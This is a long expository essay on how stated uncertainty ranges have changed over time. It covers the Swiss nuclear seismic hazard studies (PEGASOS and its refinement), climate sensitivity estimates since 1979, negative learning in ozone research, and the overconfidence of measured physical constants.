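Switzerland was the first country in Europe to try a study at the top level. Its nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, had commissioned a hazard study in 1975 and considered it out of date by 1998. In 1999 the regulator required the plant operators to produce a new one with a full account of the uncertainties. The operators' project, PEGASOS, ran from 2001 to 2004 and covered all four plant sites. Four teams of three experts described the earthquake sources, five experts assessed ground motion on rock, and four assessed the soil.

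The regulator was pleased with the method and called PEGASOS the best available basis for setting the plants' hazard assumptions (ENSI 2007). But the estimates ranged widely, and for fast vibrations the 95th fractile was nearly 6 times the 5th. ENSI's summary page, *PEGASOS*, describes a "substantial spread" and suggests refinements to reduce it.

Part of that spread came from how the project had divided the work. The ground-motion and soil experts worked in parallel, and Renault, who managed the follow-up project, acknowledges that a better shared understanding could have avoided some unnecessary uncertainty. Ordinary ground-motion models take their scatter from recordings at many sites, so it includes soil differences between sites. If a second group then adds the uncertainty about the soil at the plant, the final estimate includes the same uncertainty twice.

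The operators paid for a refinement project that ran from 2008 to 2013 with 25 main experts. The project collected new soil measurements, adapted ground-motion models to Swiss rock and used a new estimate of scatter at a single site to remove the double counting. Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, reported that the 5–95 percent range had shrunk from a factor of nearly 6 to nearly 3 for vibrations faster than 5 cycles a second, in shaking expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million years.

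The total uncertainty shrank even though two of its three components grew. The component from the earthquake sources rose slightly. The soil component rose because three measurement methods supported clearly different models of the soil. Engineers had sent waves down boreholes, sent waves between boreholes, and recorded the ground's natural background vibration. For shaking rarer than once in 100,000 years, the new soil models raised the soil component by a factor of up to 3.

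The final report in 2013 put the soil uncertainty higher than PEGASOS had. In an article completed in 2012, Renault had expected it to fall overall because the refined models removed double counting. An analyst who had relied on only one of the measurement methods would have reported a narrower range, which would probably have been overconfident given how far the methods disagreed.

Ground motion on rock was the largest source of uncertainty, and its range narrowed a great deal. Independent uncertainties add as squares, so the largest one dominates the total. In an invented example, σ is 0.5 for ground motion, 0.2 for sources and 0.1 for soil, which gives a total of √0.30, or 0.55. If ground motion falls to 0.24 while the other two rise to 0.21 and 0.12, the total drops to 0.34. The range therefore falls from about 6 to about 3.

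With k = 3, the formula for R implies that this narrowing alone would cut the mean by about a quarter, from 1.57 to 1.18 times the median, so the operators stood to gain from it. The refined means were indeed generally lower than the PEGASOS means, while some of the medians were comparable. But a new earthquake catalogue had also lowered the hazard estimates, and the regulator objected to how the project had handled it.

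### Why the regulator refused the narrower range

The new catalogue recalculated the magnitudes of past Swiss earthquakes and lowered those above 4 by about 0.1. Because earthquakes become rarer so quickly as magnitude increases, even this small shift changes the estimated rate of damaging ones. The project had planned only a light revision of the source model because its managers expected little effect, but the effect was large.

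ENSI (2015) approved of the work on ground motion and soil but rejected the source model, and with it the final results. Its reviewers raised both procedural and technical objections:

- The project closed its consultation of the source experts in 2011. Only in May 2013 did it show them the combined earthquake rates that their choices implied, when they could no longer revise anything.
- Small earthquakes dominated the data behind the 0.1 shift. Few of the data came from the larger events that matter to a plant.
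- The four teams disagreed widely about the largest possible earthquake. Their highest values for the zone containing the Leibstadt plant ran from magnitude 6.4 to 8.0. Two teams put over 90 percent of their weight below 6.1, and a third began its distribution at 6.

Lastly, the reviewers questioned whether the procedure had worked. Each team was supposed to represent the range of informed opinion, including the other teams' opinions. The reviewers reasoned that if the teams had done so, their distributions should have overlapped far more.

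ENSI's reviewers thought the refinement project (PRP) had probably reduced the uncertainty, but that the faulty source model made it "difficult to conclude that the reported PRP uncertainties are themselves valid". The factor of 3 therefore shows that careful work can narrow a stated range, but not that the narrower range was right.

The project's leaders rejected all of this in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP* (Abrahamson and Coppersmith, 2015). They said the experts had known about the catalogue problem since April 2009, had discussed it repeatedly in meetings, and had seen how their choices affected the hazard. In their view, the combined rates from 2013 were an afterthought, drawn from circles of 50 km around each plant that cut across the experts' own zones. The teams' values for the largest earthquakes had no reason to match, they argued, because each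 team had drawn its zones differently. They added that later guidance no longer required a team to represent the whole profession and asked instead for the range of technically defensible interpretations.

ENSI and the leaders disagreed partly over whether the experts had received enough information and held enough workshops. ENSI accepted that the experts had received extensive tests of the effects on hazard, but thought they still needed to see the combined rates. The leaders conceded that early planning had not foreseen the importance of the catalogue. They accused ENSI of demanding a third workshop that had already taken place, but ENSI's report mentions that workshop. ENSI's reviewers had counted only the workshops after the introductory one.

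The leaders' best argument was that the Swiss Seismological Service had built its own national hazard model in 2015, independently of the project, and got similar results at the four sites. They reasoned that the two sets of results should have differed if the source model had been badly wrong.

ENSI had meanwhile questioned the source experts directly in April 2015 and had not been reassured. That July it began its own calculations, keeping the project's ground-motion and soil models but using the Seismological Service's source model (ENSI, 2016). ENSI's *Updated seismic hazard assumptions require new safety cases to be drawn up* reports that the combined model in most cases gave higher results than either of the models it came from.

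That outcome weakens the leaders' comparison. Two complete models can agree because their differences cancel, so their agreement is weak evidence that each part is right. If one model assumes few earthquakes and strong shaking, and the other many earthquakes and weak shaking, both may produce the same hazard estimate. Combining the many earthquakes of one with the strong shaking of the other then gives a higher estimate than either model.

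The combined model may not have been better, because parts taken from different models might not fit together. Someone who builds a source model and a ground-motion model together can make sure that both use the same magnitude scale, and ENSI's own reviewers had insisted on this. The operators complained of inconsistencies in method and procedure and asked to use the refinement results instead. ENSI (2016) refused, noting that even under the SSHAC guidance, following a level 3 or 4 procedure does not guarantee a regulator's acceptance.

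In May 2016 the regulator ordered the plants to adopt the higher figures, which in some cases exceeded even the interim assumptions used after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The operators had to update their existing safety cases by the end of 2018, their probabilistic risk analyses by mid-2019 and a more detailed safety case by September 2020. Under the test described in ENSI's *Leibstadt and Beznau nuclear power plants can withstand infrequent severe earthquakes* (2024), an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years must not expose anyone to more than 100 millisieverts of radiation, and one expected once in 1,000 years must not expose anyone to more than 1 millisievert.

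ENSI approved the first stage for all plants in 2021 and the second in 2022. Leibstadt and Beznau had passed the third by 2024. Gösgen met the requirement for the 10,000-year earthquake, but ENSI's *Gösgen nuclear power plant can withstand category 3 earthquakes* (2025) reports that the regulator wanted more evidence for the 1,000-year one. Although the dispute over the range was never resolved, ENSI could still give engineers a question they could answer by choosing a demanding figure and asking whether the plants could withstand it.

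### Thirty studies compared

The Swiss history is a single case, in which the range narrowed. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas looked for a general pattern in thirty published site-specific studies, twenty-nine of nuclear facilities and one of an offshore oil platform. Fourteen of the thirty followed the SSHAC procedure at some level.

They measured the epistemic uncertainty of each study in four ways:

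- The standard deviation of a bell curve fitted to the logarithms of the fractiles. This is the σ they prefer, because it measures the spread directly.
- The ratio of the 84th fractile to the 16th, on a logarithmic scale.
- The mean-to-median ratio R.
- The σ obtained by working backwards from R and the steepness of the hazard curve.

The first two measures agreed almost perfectly. R was a poor guide to width, because a few extreme branches can raise the mean without moving the fractiles much. R was usually between 1.0 and 1.5, so the doubling in the worked example above would be unusual. Most values of σ were between 0.3 and 0.6.

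σ showed no clear pattern across SSHAC levels, whereas it should rise with the level if rigour widened ranges as a rule. Level 3 studies had only slightly higher averages than studies outside the procedure, and they varied less among themselves. σ showed no clear trend with publication date either. Geology mattered more. Ranges tended to be wider in stable regions, where earthquakes are few and data scarce, than in active ones.

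The two engineers had expected more uncertainty about rarer shaking, but σ stayed about the same from the 475-year to the 100,000-year level. They had also expected that modelling the soil would add to the uncertainty about shaking in the rock. Instead, the range for fast vibrations narrowed at several soil sites, perhaps because soft ground doesn't fully transmit the strongest shaking, which would lower the upper fractiles but not the lower ones.

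Repeat studies of the same site are the closest test of whether more rigorous assessment widens uncertainty. Eight of the sites had more than one study, and at most of them the later range was clearly narrower, as expected when analysts build on earlier data. At the Koeberg plant in South Africa, a 2022 study that did not follow the SSHAC procedure gave a σ of about 1.2 for the 475-year level, while a SSHAC level 2 study two years later gave lower values in line with other sites. A 2014 study of Vogtle also gave a far narrower range than Livermore's. At Hanford in Washington State, the two results for rock were nearly identical, though the reports appeared only a year apart.

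At the Yucca Mountain waste site, by contrast, the estimated uncertainty grew. A preliminary study from 1996 gave a σ of about 0.2 for one-second vibrations at the 10,000-year level, and the level 4 study that followed gave about 0.5. On the bell-curve assumption, the 5–95 percent range grew from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 5. With k = 3, the mean would rise from 1.06 to 1.45 times the median. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think the second study probably described the uncertainty more fully. They do not know why the first study gave such a low σ, but 0.2 is unusual for such a site and 0.5 is typical.

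So rigour does not consistently widen ranges in this field. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a thorough study widens the range when the earlier one left out much of the uncertainty. Consistent with this, earlier work by Douglas and others found that some regional and national hazard studies had ranges about half as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as those from SSHAC level 3 and 4 studies. But two national studies and a regional one gave ranges at Beznau comparable to those of PEGASOS and its refinement.

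The comparison is also a limited test of rigour, because the sixteen studies without a SSHAC level were careful too. Nuclear regulators impose strict demands on every study, and many analysts outside the SSHAC procedure borrow parts of it. The comparison therefore can't show much about the effect of moving from careless to careful work. Repeat studies have a different problem, because the later one usually has more data as well as a better procedure, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

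A typical σ may still be wrong. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest using their results as a benchmark, so that an analyst with an unusually high or low value looks for the reason. They also warn against anchoring, where analysts drift towards the usual value because it is usual. If that happens, ranges will become more similar without becoming more accurate.

### The dispute over rising estimates

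Modern studies have often produced higher hazard estimates than the studies they replaced. In *Why Do Modern Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analyses Often Lead to Increased Hazard Estimates?*, Bommer and Abrahamson (2006) attribute the increases mainly to the older studies' neglect or poor handling of the scatter in ground motion.

If the invented site had no scatter, the large earthquake would always produce 0.15 g and the small one 0.05 g, so shaking would never exceed 0.3 g. With scatter, it exceeds 0.3 g once in 3,600 years. The formula for R also applies to scatter, because scatter affects the hazard curve in the same way as a spread of branches affects the mean. With k = 3 and a scatter of 0.6, leaving scatter out understates the shaking at a given frequency by about 40 percent.

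This is a strong explanation for a rise in the whole set of curves, including the median. But it can't explain why Livermore's mean exceeded EPRI's when their medians were close, or show how wide the epistemic range should be. An old study may have had a low estimate because it left out scatter, a narrow range because it used a single model, or both.

Klügel, an engineer at the Gösgen plant, argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method for assessing earthquake hazards at Swiss nuclear power plants* (2005) that PEGASOS had overestimated the hazard because the SSHAC procedure accumulates the experts' subjective uncertainties without properly testing their models against observations. Musson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on PEGASOS, replied that his own checks against the data were unsound. Members of the SSHAC committee added that he had misunderstood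 their procedure.

Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Klügel worked for a plant that would have to meet the new requirement and his critics were defending their own study. Later work supports Klügel on one point, that PEGASOS counted some uncertainty twice. The fault lay in how the Swiss teams divided the work, and they corrected it in the refinement project without giving up the SSHAC procedure. Planning for one chosen earthquake, as some critics of probabilistic analysis prefer, would still require someone to decide how large the earthquake should be and how far above the median the shaking might go.

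Seth Stein and colleagues compared hazard maps with the shaking that people reported in past earthquakes, and found that maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France appeared to predict stronger shaking than had occurred. Old reports describe effects such as fallen chimneys, so researchers have to convert the maps' accelerations into a scale of observed effects before comparing the two. Later work by the same circle of researchers traced much of the mismatch to this conversion, so modern estimates may not be as far too high as the comparison suggested.

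Such tests are also most informative about fairly common shaking. Over 160 years of records, about 29 percent of sites should have shaking above their 475-year level. That gives researchers a useful number of exceedances to count, although these aren't all independent, because one large earthquake can affect many neighbouring sites. Only 1.6 percent of sites should exceed their 10,000-year level, which is the one that matters for a nuclear plant. Counting exceedances also tests only one hazard curve, usually the mean, so it can't show whether the 5th and 95th fractiles are the right distance apart.

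Ancient rocks balanced on narrow bases provide a longer record, since strong enough shaking would have toppled them. James Brune and others argued from such rocks near Yucca Mountain, some of which had stood for more than 10,000 years, that the site had not experienced the strongest shaking in the hazard estimates. The argument depends on two uncertain quantities, how long each rock has been balanced and how much force it can withstand. Even so, the rocks provide one of the few checks on rare shaking that do not rely on the experts who produced the range.

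## Estimates of climate sensitivity since 1979

Climate scientists have been estimating equilibrium climate sensitivity for far longer than engineers have been re-studying any single nuclear site. It is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Since 1979 its stated range has narrowed, widened and narrowed again, and researchers now disagree about whether it has narrowed further.

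### Why the range has a long upper tail

The Earth warms when it takes in more energy from the sun than it sends back to space. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, start from a simple energy balance:

N = F − λT

N is the energy imbalance, in watts per square metre. F is the forcing, meaning the push from greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and T is the warming so far. The feedback parameter λ is the extra energy the planet sheds for each degree it warms. Once the planet has finished warming, N is zero. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, so:

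climate sensitivity = 4 ÷ λ

Anything that traps more heat or reflects less sunlight as the world warms makes λ smaller and the sensitivity larger. The effect of clouds is the hardest to estimate.

Dividing by an uncertain number gives a lopsided result, as Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker emphasised in 2007. Suppose scientists' uncertainty about λ follows a bell curve centred on 1.33, with a standard deviation of 0.4:

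| Fractile of sensitivity | λ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.99 | 2.0 °C |
| 17th | 1.72 | 2.3 °C |
| 50th | 1.33 | 3.0 °C |
| 83rd | 0.95 | 4.2 °C |
| 95th | 0.68 | 5.9 °C |

The 5th percentile is 1 °C below the median and the 95th is almost 3 °C above it, even though the uncertainty about λ is symmetrical. If research halved the standard deviation of λ, the bottom of the range would rise by 0.4 °C and the top would fall by 1.9 °C. The bell curve for λ is an assumption, and it can't be exactly right, because it gives a tiny probability to values below zero, at which the planet would never stop warming.

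### What each stated range meant

| Year | Source | Range | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5 °C | None |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| 2020 | Sherwood's synthesis | 2.6–3.9 °C | 66% |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 °C | At least 66% |

A US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney produced the first range. The committee used two early climate models and considered how the processes those models neglected might change the answer. It kept the models' average as its best guess but allowed for a large error in either direction. Sherwood and Forest consider this an admirable precedent.

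The committee did not say how likely the true value was to fall inside its range. The IPCC later adopted the same numbers and called the range "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66 percent. Because only the later range has a stated probability, nobody can tell whether uncertainty grew or shrank between 1979 and 2013, and the matching figures do not show that scientists learned nothing in between.

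From 2007 to 2013, however, the range did widen. *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* (Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2015) notes that the IPCC also withdrew its best estimate of 3 °C. By then, estimates based on the warming since the nineteenth century were coming out lower than those based on models or ancient climates. According to *Climate Sensitivity* (Gavin, 2020), a post on the scientists' blog RealClimate, nobody had a quantitative explanation for the mismatch in 2013. The IPCC is not allowed to do its own research, which limited its ability to resolve the conflict statistically. Widening the range was a reasonable response to conflicting data.

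### Why the range narrowed in 2020 while the models spread apart

Sherwood and 24 co-authors (2020) produced the most formal of these assessments. They used three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates (chiefly the last ice age and the Pliocene, a warm period about 3 million years ago). For each possible sensitivity, they estimated how likely all this evidence would be if that value were correct.

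A hypothetical comparison of 3 °C and 5 °C shows how combining lines of evidence narrows a range. Suppose the cloud evidence is half as likely if the sensitivity is 5 °C as if it is 3 °C, the ice-age evidence is one-third as likely, and the recent warming is equally likely either way. No single line rules out 5 °C, but multiplying the three ratios cuts the odds of 5 °C against 3 °C to a sixth of what they were. Multiplying is valid only if the lines of evidence do not share an error.

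All three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2 °C, and past climates gave the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C. Sherwood and his co-authors arrived at a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, less than half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. Sherwood and Forest attribute the change partly to new evidence and partly to the new method.

Researchers had also found an explanation for the mismatch that troubled the IPCC in 2013. Feedbacks depend on where the ocean warms as well as how much, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. In recent decades parts of the eastern Pacific warmed slowly or cooled, which encouraged low clouds there. Eos' *Patterns of surface warming matter for climate sensitivity* explains that such clouds cool the planet efficiently and offset some of the warming. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues conclude in *Sea-surface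 temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* that this biased the estimates of sensitivity based on recent warming.

Some round figures show how large the error could be. If the forcing so far is 2.7 watts per square metre, the imbalance is 0.9 and the warming is 1.2 °C, then λ is (2.7 − 0.9) ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, which implies a sensitivity of 2.7 °C. But if the clouds over the eastern Pacific later thin and λ settles at 1.0, the true sensitivity is 4 °C.

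The narrow range depends partly on the choice of prior, the probability an analyst gives each value before looking at the evidence. An analyst who considers every value of λ equally likely must consider a sensitivity between 2 and 3 °C (λ from 1.33 to 2) to be 15 times as likely as one between 9 and 10 °C (λ from 0.40 to 0.44). An analyst who considers every sensitivity equally likely gives the two intervals the same probability. Both analysts could call their prior neutral. Sherwood and Forest report that switching between two priors that researchers in the field advocate moved one end of the range as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence.

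With such alternative choices, the 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. That is narrower than the IPCC's 2013 range but only slightly narrower than its 2007 range, so how much the synthesis reduced the uncertainty depends on which of its ranges one quotes. The synthesis also estimated a slightly different quantity, based on the first 150 years of warming, which in most models is a little below the full equilibrium value. In 2021 the IPCC gave a range of 2.5 to 4 °C, a little wider than the synthesis's main result.

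Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments and pool the results. In CMIP6, the latest complete round, the models' sensitivities ranged from 1.9 to 5.6 °C, a wider spread than in the previous round, and about a dozen models exceeded 4.5 °C.

This doesn't contradict the narrower range, because a collection of models is not a random sample of possible climates. Modelling centres share ideas and errors, and some submit several versions of one model. Gavin, a co-author of the synthesis, calls it a fortunate coincidence that earlier models had all fallen within the assessed range. A high-sensitivity model can also fail when tested against past climates. Sherwood and Forest describe one that simulated far larger changes than the geological evidence allows, while an improved model with a sensitivity of 4 °C did well. The synthesis did not rule out the other high-sensitivity models,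 though, and called for modellers to run them on past climates first.

### Claims of a still narrower range

Several teams have since published narrower ranges, but Sherwood and Forest are not convinced by any of them. They object that each team chose one plausible set of assumptions and reported only the uncertainty that remained under those assumptions. Before 2020, this practice produced probability distributions that barely overlapped, even though they were based on essentially the same evidence.

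One team used satellite observations of low clouds to narrow the range, but assumed that different types of cloud vary independently and that regional changes apply to the whole globe. Another team combined the warming record with a narrower estimate of the cooling from aerosols (fine airborne particles, mostly from pollution). It got a slightly higher sensitivity, but counted only the effect of sulphate particles on shallow clouds.

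The largest revision came from a critic who reused the synthesis's method and got a narrower and substantially lower range. The critic said the synthesis contained errors. Sherwood and Forest reply that these were differences of opinion about method and hardly affected the result. They think the range fell mainly because the critic rejected a large pattern effect and assumed less cooling from aerosols, which together made the warming record look like strong evidence against a high sensitivity.

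Sherwood led the synthesis that he is defending here. But the criticism applies whichever way a study moved the estimate, including to the aerosol paper, which raised it. Sherwood and Forest recommend averaging over the alternative assumptions that nobody can rule out, as the engineer did with the two flood models, and possibly widening the result further in case they all share a fault.

They also doubt that measuring more precisely what scientists already measure well would help. The current energy imbalance is well known, but inferring the sensitivity from it is hard because scientists must also know the forcing. That includes the effect of aerosols today and of those in the air before industrialisation, when nobody measured them.

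### New evidence from satellites and past climates

Since 2001, satellites have recorded a rising energy imbalance, and it has risen faster than most models simulate. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that the trend in the total imbalance does little to narrow estimates of sensitivity, because models with very different sensitivities produce similar totals. They then separated the extra sunlight the Earth absorbs as it warms, which adds to the imbalance, from the extra heat it gives off, which reduces it. The satellites show strong trends in both, while models with a low sensitivity show only weak ones.

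All the models with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less fell outside the range of the satellite observations. Myhre and colleagues ran models with the observed sea temperatures to check whether the unusual pattern of ocean warming could explain the mismatch, but the low-sensitivity models still fell well short of the observations. A sensitivity of 2.5 °C would fit only if the models understated the recent warming effect of cleaner air by at least half.

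Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, found that models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C best matched the average size of the imbalance from 2001 to 2025. They could not establish why most models understate the upward trend. They think natural variation or wrongly specified forcing is a better explanation than a sensitivity that is too low, because the models first overshoot the observations and then undershoot them, getting the average about right.

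Evidence from past climates at first seemed to imply a higher climate sensitivity, but now suggests a lower one. Recent reconstructions suggest that the Pliocene was about 4 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, up from 3 °C in earlier assessments. Taken at face value, this implies a sensitivity of 4.8 °C. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) argue that this inference is wrong because the Pliocene had its own pattern effect. Its smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and land surfaces warmed the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic more than carbon dioxide alone would have. That extra warming thinned the low clouds and amplified warming across the planet.

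To measure the effect, Cooper and colleagues ran five atmospheric models with several reconstructed patterns of Pliocene sea temperature and compared the results with those for the pattern expected from doubled carbon dioxide. In all five models, the planet shed less heat per degree in the Pliocene. The average difference in λ was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.32. They combined this correction with a similar one for the last ice age and the other evidence from the 2020 synthesis. The resulting median sensitivity was 2.8 °C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.4 °C and a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. With a prior that treats all sensitivities as equally likely, the 66 percent range was 2.6 to 3.8 °C.

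Cooper and colleagues narrowed the range by adding an uncertain process that earlier work had left out, although adding structural uncertainty usually widens a range. In a rough calculation from their Pliocene figures, a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre and a warming of 4.1 °C give a λ of 0.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Including the process raises λ to 1.32 and its standard deviation to about 0.46. But the 66 percent range for sensitivity shrinks from about 3.2–6.2 °C to 2.3–4.5 °C, because a given error in λ changes sensitivity much less when λ is large.

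The two kinds of evidence do not agree well. More than half the probability in Cooper and colleagues' main result lies below 2.93 °C, where Myhre and colleagues found no model that fits the satellite observations. Both studies may have missed some structural uncertainties. Few geological records exist for the Southern Ocean, and a comparison across climate models can mislead if the models share an error. An assessor who picked the narrowest of these ranges would repeat the mistake that Sherwood and Forest describe.

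Estimates of nearer-term warming are similarly split. The transient climate response is the warming when carbon dioxide, rising by 1 percent a year, has doubled. It is lower than the equilibrium value because the deep ocean is still warming at that point. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (June 2026) used observed warming up to 2024 to estimate a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (March 2026) estimated 1.9 to 2.6 °C after trying to filter out natural variation, which they argued had held down recent warming and biased earlier estimates of this kind.

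Each paper claims to have reduced the uncertainty, and each range is narrower than the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C. But the two ranges differ enough that combining them, as equally weighted bell curves, gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.5 °C, almost as wide as the IPCC's.

### When new information leads away from the truth

Negative learning, the movement of beliefs away from the truth, usually happens when a model lacks something important, and it can make scientists more confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the warming record implied a sensitivity of 2.7 °C when the true value was 4 °C. An analyst who did not know about the pattern effect would use each decade of better measurements to narrow the range around 2.7 °C, and the range would soon exclude 4 °C even though the statistics were correct.

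Ozone research went wrong in this way. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* recounts that in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences evaluation projected a global ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent over a century if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate. Two years later, another US review projected a loss of only 2 to 4 percent if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. The figure fell partly because emissions were lower and partly because revised chemistry made ozone seem less sensitive. Many governments took this as support for waiting.

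In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica in October had dropped by about 30 percent. The projections were for the global average, so a seasonal loss over one region did not by itself refute them. But no study had predicted a loss in that part of the atmosphere, and ozone over the middle latitudes later turned out to be falling faster than the models had indicated. Chemists had been measuring the reactions between gases more and more accurately, but their models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which they had assumed were too slow to matter. *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) concludes that science is most likely to mislead policymakers when few observations are available and simplified models stand in for a complex system.

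The West Antarctic ice sheet may be another case. *West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* (2008) traces the concern to John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that climate change could cause a large part of the sheet to collapse and raise the sea by 5 metres. In the 1990s, scientists judged the ice less vulnerable, using models that lacked some of the processes that seem to govern fast-moving ice. Opinion shifted back after sections of the Larsen ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up rapidly. Nobody yet knows how the West Antarctic sheet will respond, so it is too early to say for certain that the assessments of the 1990s were further from the truth than Mercer's warning.

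Negative learning can occur with or without widening. The ozone projections became more reassuring as knowledge of the gas reactions improved, so the reported uncertainty gave governments no sign of the mistake. The IPCC widened its range in 2013, and if later work is right that a sensitivity below 2 °C is very unlikely, the change also shifted some probability in the wrong direction. But the wider range still contained the values that the evidence now favours, which a narrow range based only on the warming record might not have done. The width therefore gave some protection against an error that nobody could yet explain.

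This comparison is easier to make in hindsight. An assessor in 1984 could not have known that the missing reactions mattered, but could have asked which processes the models left out and what evidence showed that those processes were slow.

### Why a lower bottom can be bad news

In 2013 the IPCC reduced the lower end of its range from 2 to 1.5 °C and left the upper end unchanged. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue that this change, which many people would have taken as good news, may have been bad news. A reduced lower end makes mild warming more likely, but it also implies greater uncertainty, and society should pay more to avoid an uncertain danger if the worst outcomes are disproportionately harmful. They reach the same conclusion about the IPCC's withdrawal of its best estimate, and say both results hold "under reasonable assumptions".

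Two assumptions are enough to work through the argument. The first is that climate sensitivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to put 66 percent of the probability in the IPCC's range. The second is that damage grows with the cube of the warming, so twice the warming does eight times the damage.

| | 2007 range | 2013 range |
|---|---|---|
| 66% range | 2–4.5 °C | 1.5–4.5 °C |
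| Median | 3.0 °C | 2.6 °C |
| 95th fractile | 6.0 °C | 6.7 °C |
| Chance of more than 6 °C | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Average damage (arbitrary units) | 61 | 78 |

The median falls, but the average damage rises by 28 percent. A society that aims to avoid the average damage should therefore pay more to do so despite the lower median, and more still if it is also risk-averse.

Both assumptions matter. Average damage would hardly change if damage grew with the square of the warming, and it would fall by about 7 percent if damage grew in proportion to the warming. The choice of a bell curve matters even more. Widening the curve adds probability at both ends, including above 6 °C, even though the IPCC's upper figure stayed at 4.5 °C. If the new evidence had only moved probability from the middle of the range to the bottom and left the probability above 4.5 °C unchanged, average damage would have fallen.

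The IPCC's two numbers do not show which of these happened. Anyone who uses a range to decide how much to spend needs to know the probability of a value above its upper end, which a 66 percent range does not give.

### How slowly observation rules out the high values

Waiting for more data reduces uncertainty about climate sensitivity least where that uncertainty matters most. *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* (2014) used an energy-balance model to simulate worlds with known sensitivities, then calculated when an observer with records of surface temperature and ocean heat could tell them apart.

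| Pair of sensitivities | Difference in λ | Distinguishable by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 °C | 1.33 | 2030 |
| 3 and 4.5 °C | 0.44 | 2040 |
| 4.5 and 6 °C | 0.22 | 2065 |

The middle column, which is 4 divided by each sensitivity, shows part of the difficulty. The first two sensitivities are 1.5 °C apart, as are the last two, but the physical difference between the last two is only a sixth as large. The ocean also takes longer to respond when the sensitivity is high, so a very sensitive world can look much like a moderately sensitive one for decades. On these figures, a government that waits to learn whether the sensitivity is 4.5 or 6 °C would wait until about 2065.

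Assuming complete data on ocean heat makes the dates earlier, while using only global totals makes them later, because the split that Myhre and colleagues used draws more information from the same years. The experiments also assume that the observer has the right model. An observer who was wrong about aerosols or the pattern effect could take longer to identify the right world, or could confidently pick the wrong one.

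Observing the present climate is also only one way to estimate climate sensitivity. The largest narrowing of the estimated range so far came in 2020, when scientists combined the warming record with the physics of clouds and evidence from ancient climates.

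## How often experts' stated ranges have been too narrow

Many quantities that physicists and forecasters estimated were later measured, so their stated ranges can be checked. In most fields with such a record, the ranges missed the later value more often than they should have. Published ranges for climate sensitivity and the rate of 10,000-year earthquakes can't yet be checked this way, because nobody knows the true values.

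### Physical constants

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with newer ones. They counted a new result as a surprise if it differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation that the original physicists had reported. If those physicists had judged their errors correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, about 2 percent of results would have been surprises. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual share between 10 and 40 percent.

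The 2 percent benchmark assumes that the new measurement is much more precise than the old one. If the two were equally precise, they would differ by that much about 10 percent of the time by chance. The low end of the result may therefore show little overconfidence, but chance can't explain the high end.

More research did not always make stated ranges more reliable. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,796 km per second for the speed of light, with an error of 4. In 1941 he recommended 299,776, with the same error. The modern value is 299,792.458, so the earlier range contained it and the later one missed by about four times its stated error. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) shows a similar history for the Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The error bars of its successive recommended values repeatedly failed to overlap.

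*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) reports the largest check, which covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. It paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined error, which avoids the benchmark problem.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs more than 2 standard errors apart | Distance that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (expected) | 4.6% | 2.0 standard errors |
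| Properties of stable particles | 9.1% | 2.5 |
| Medical trials | 18% | 3.5 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 9.0 |

Results disagreed most in the laboratory comparisons, where many teams measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. This fits an old suspicion that scientists who know the expected value stop looking for mistakes once their result matches it. The laboratories also varied in quality, but even when national laboratories compared their measurement standards, 23 percent of pairs differed by more than 2 standard errors.

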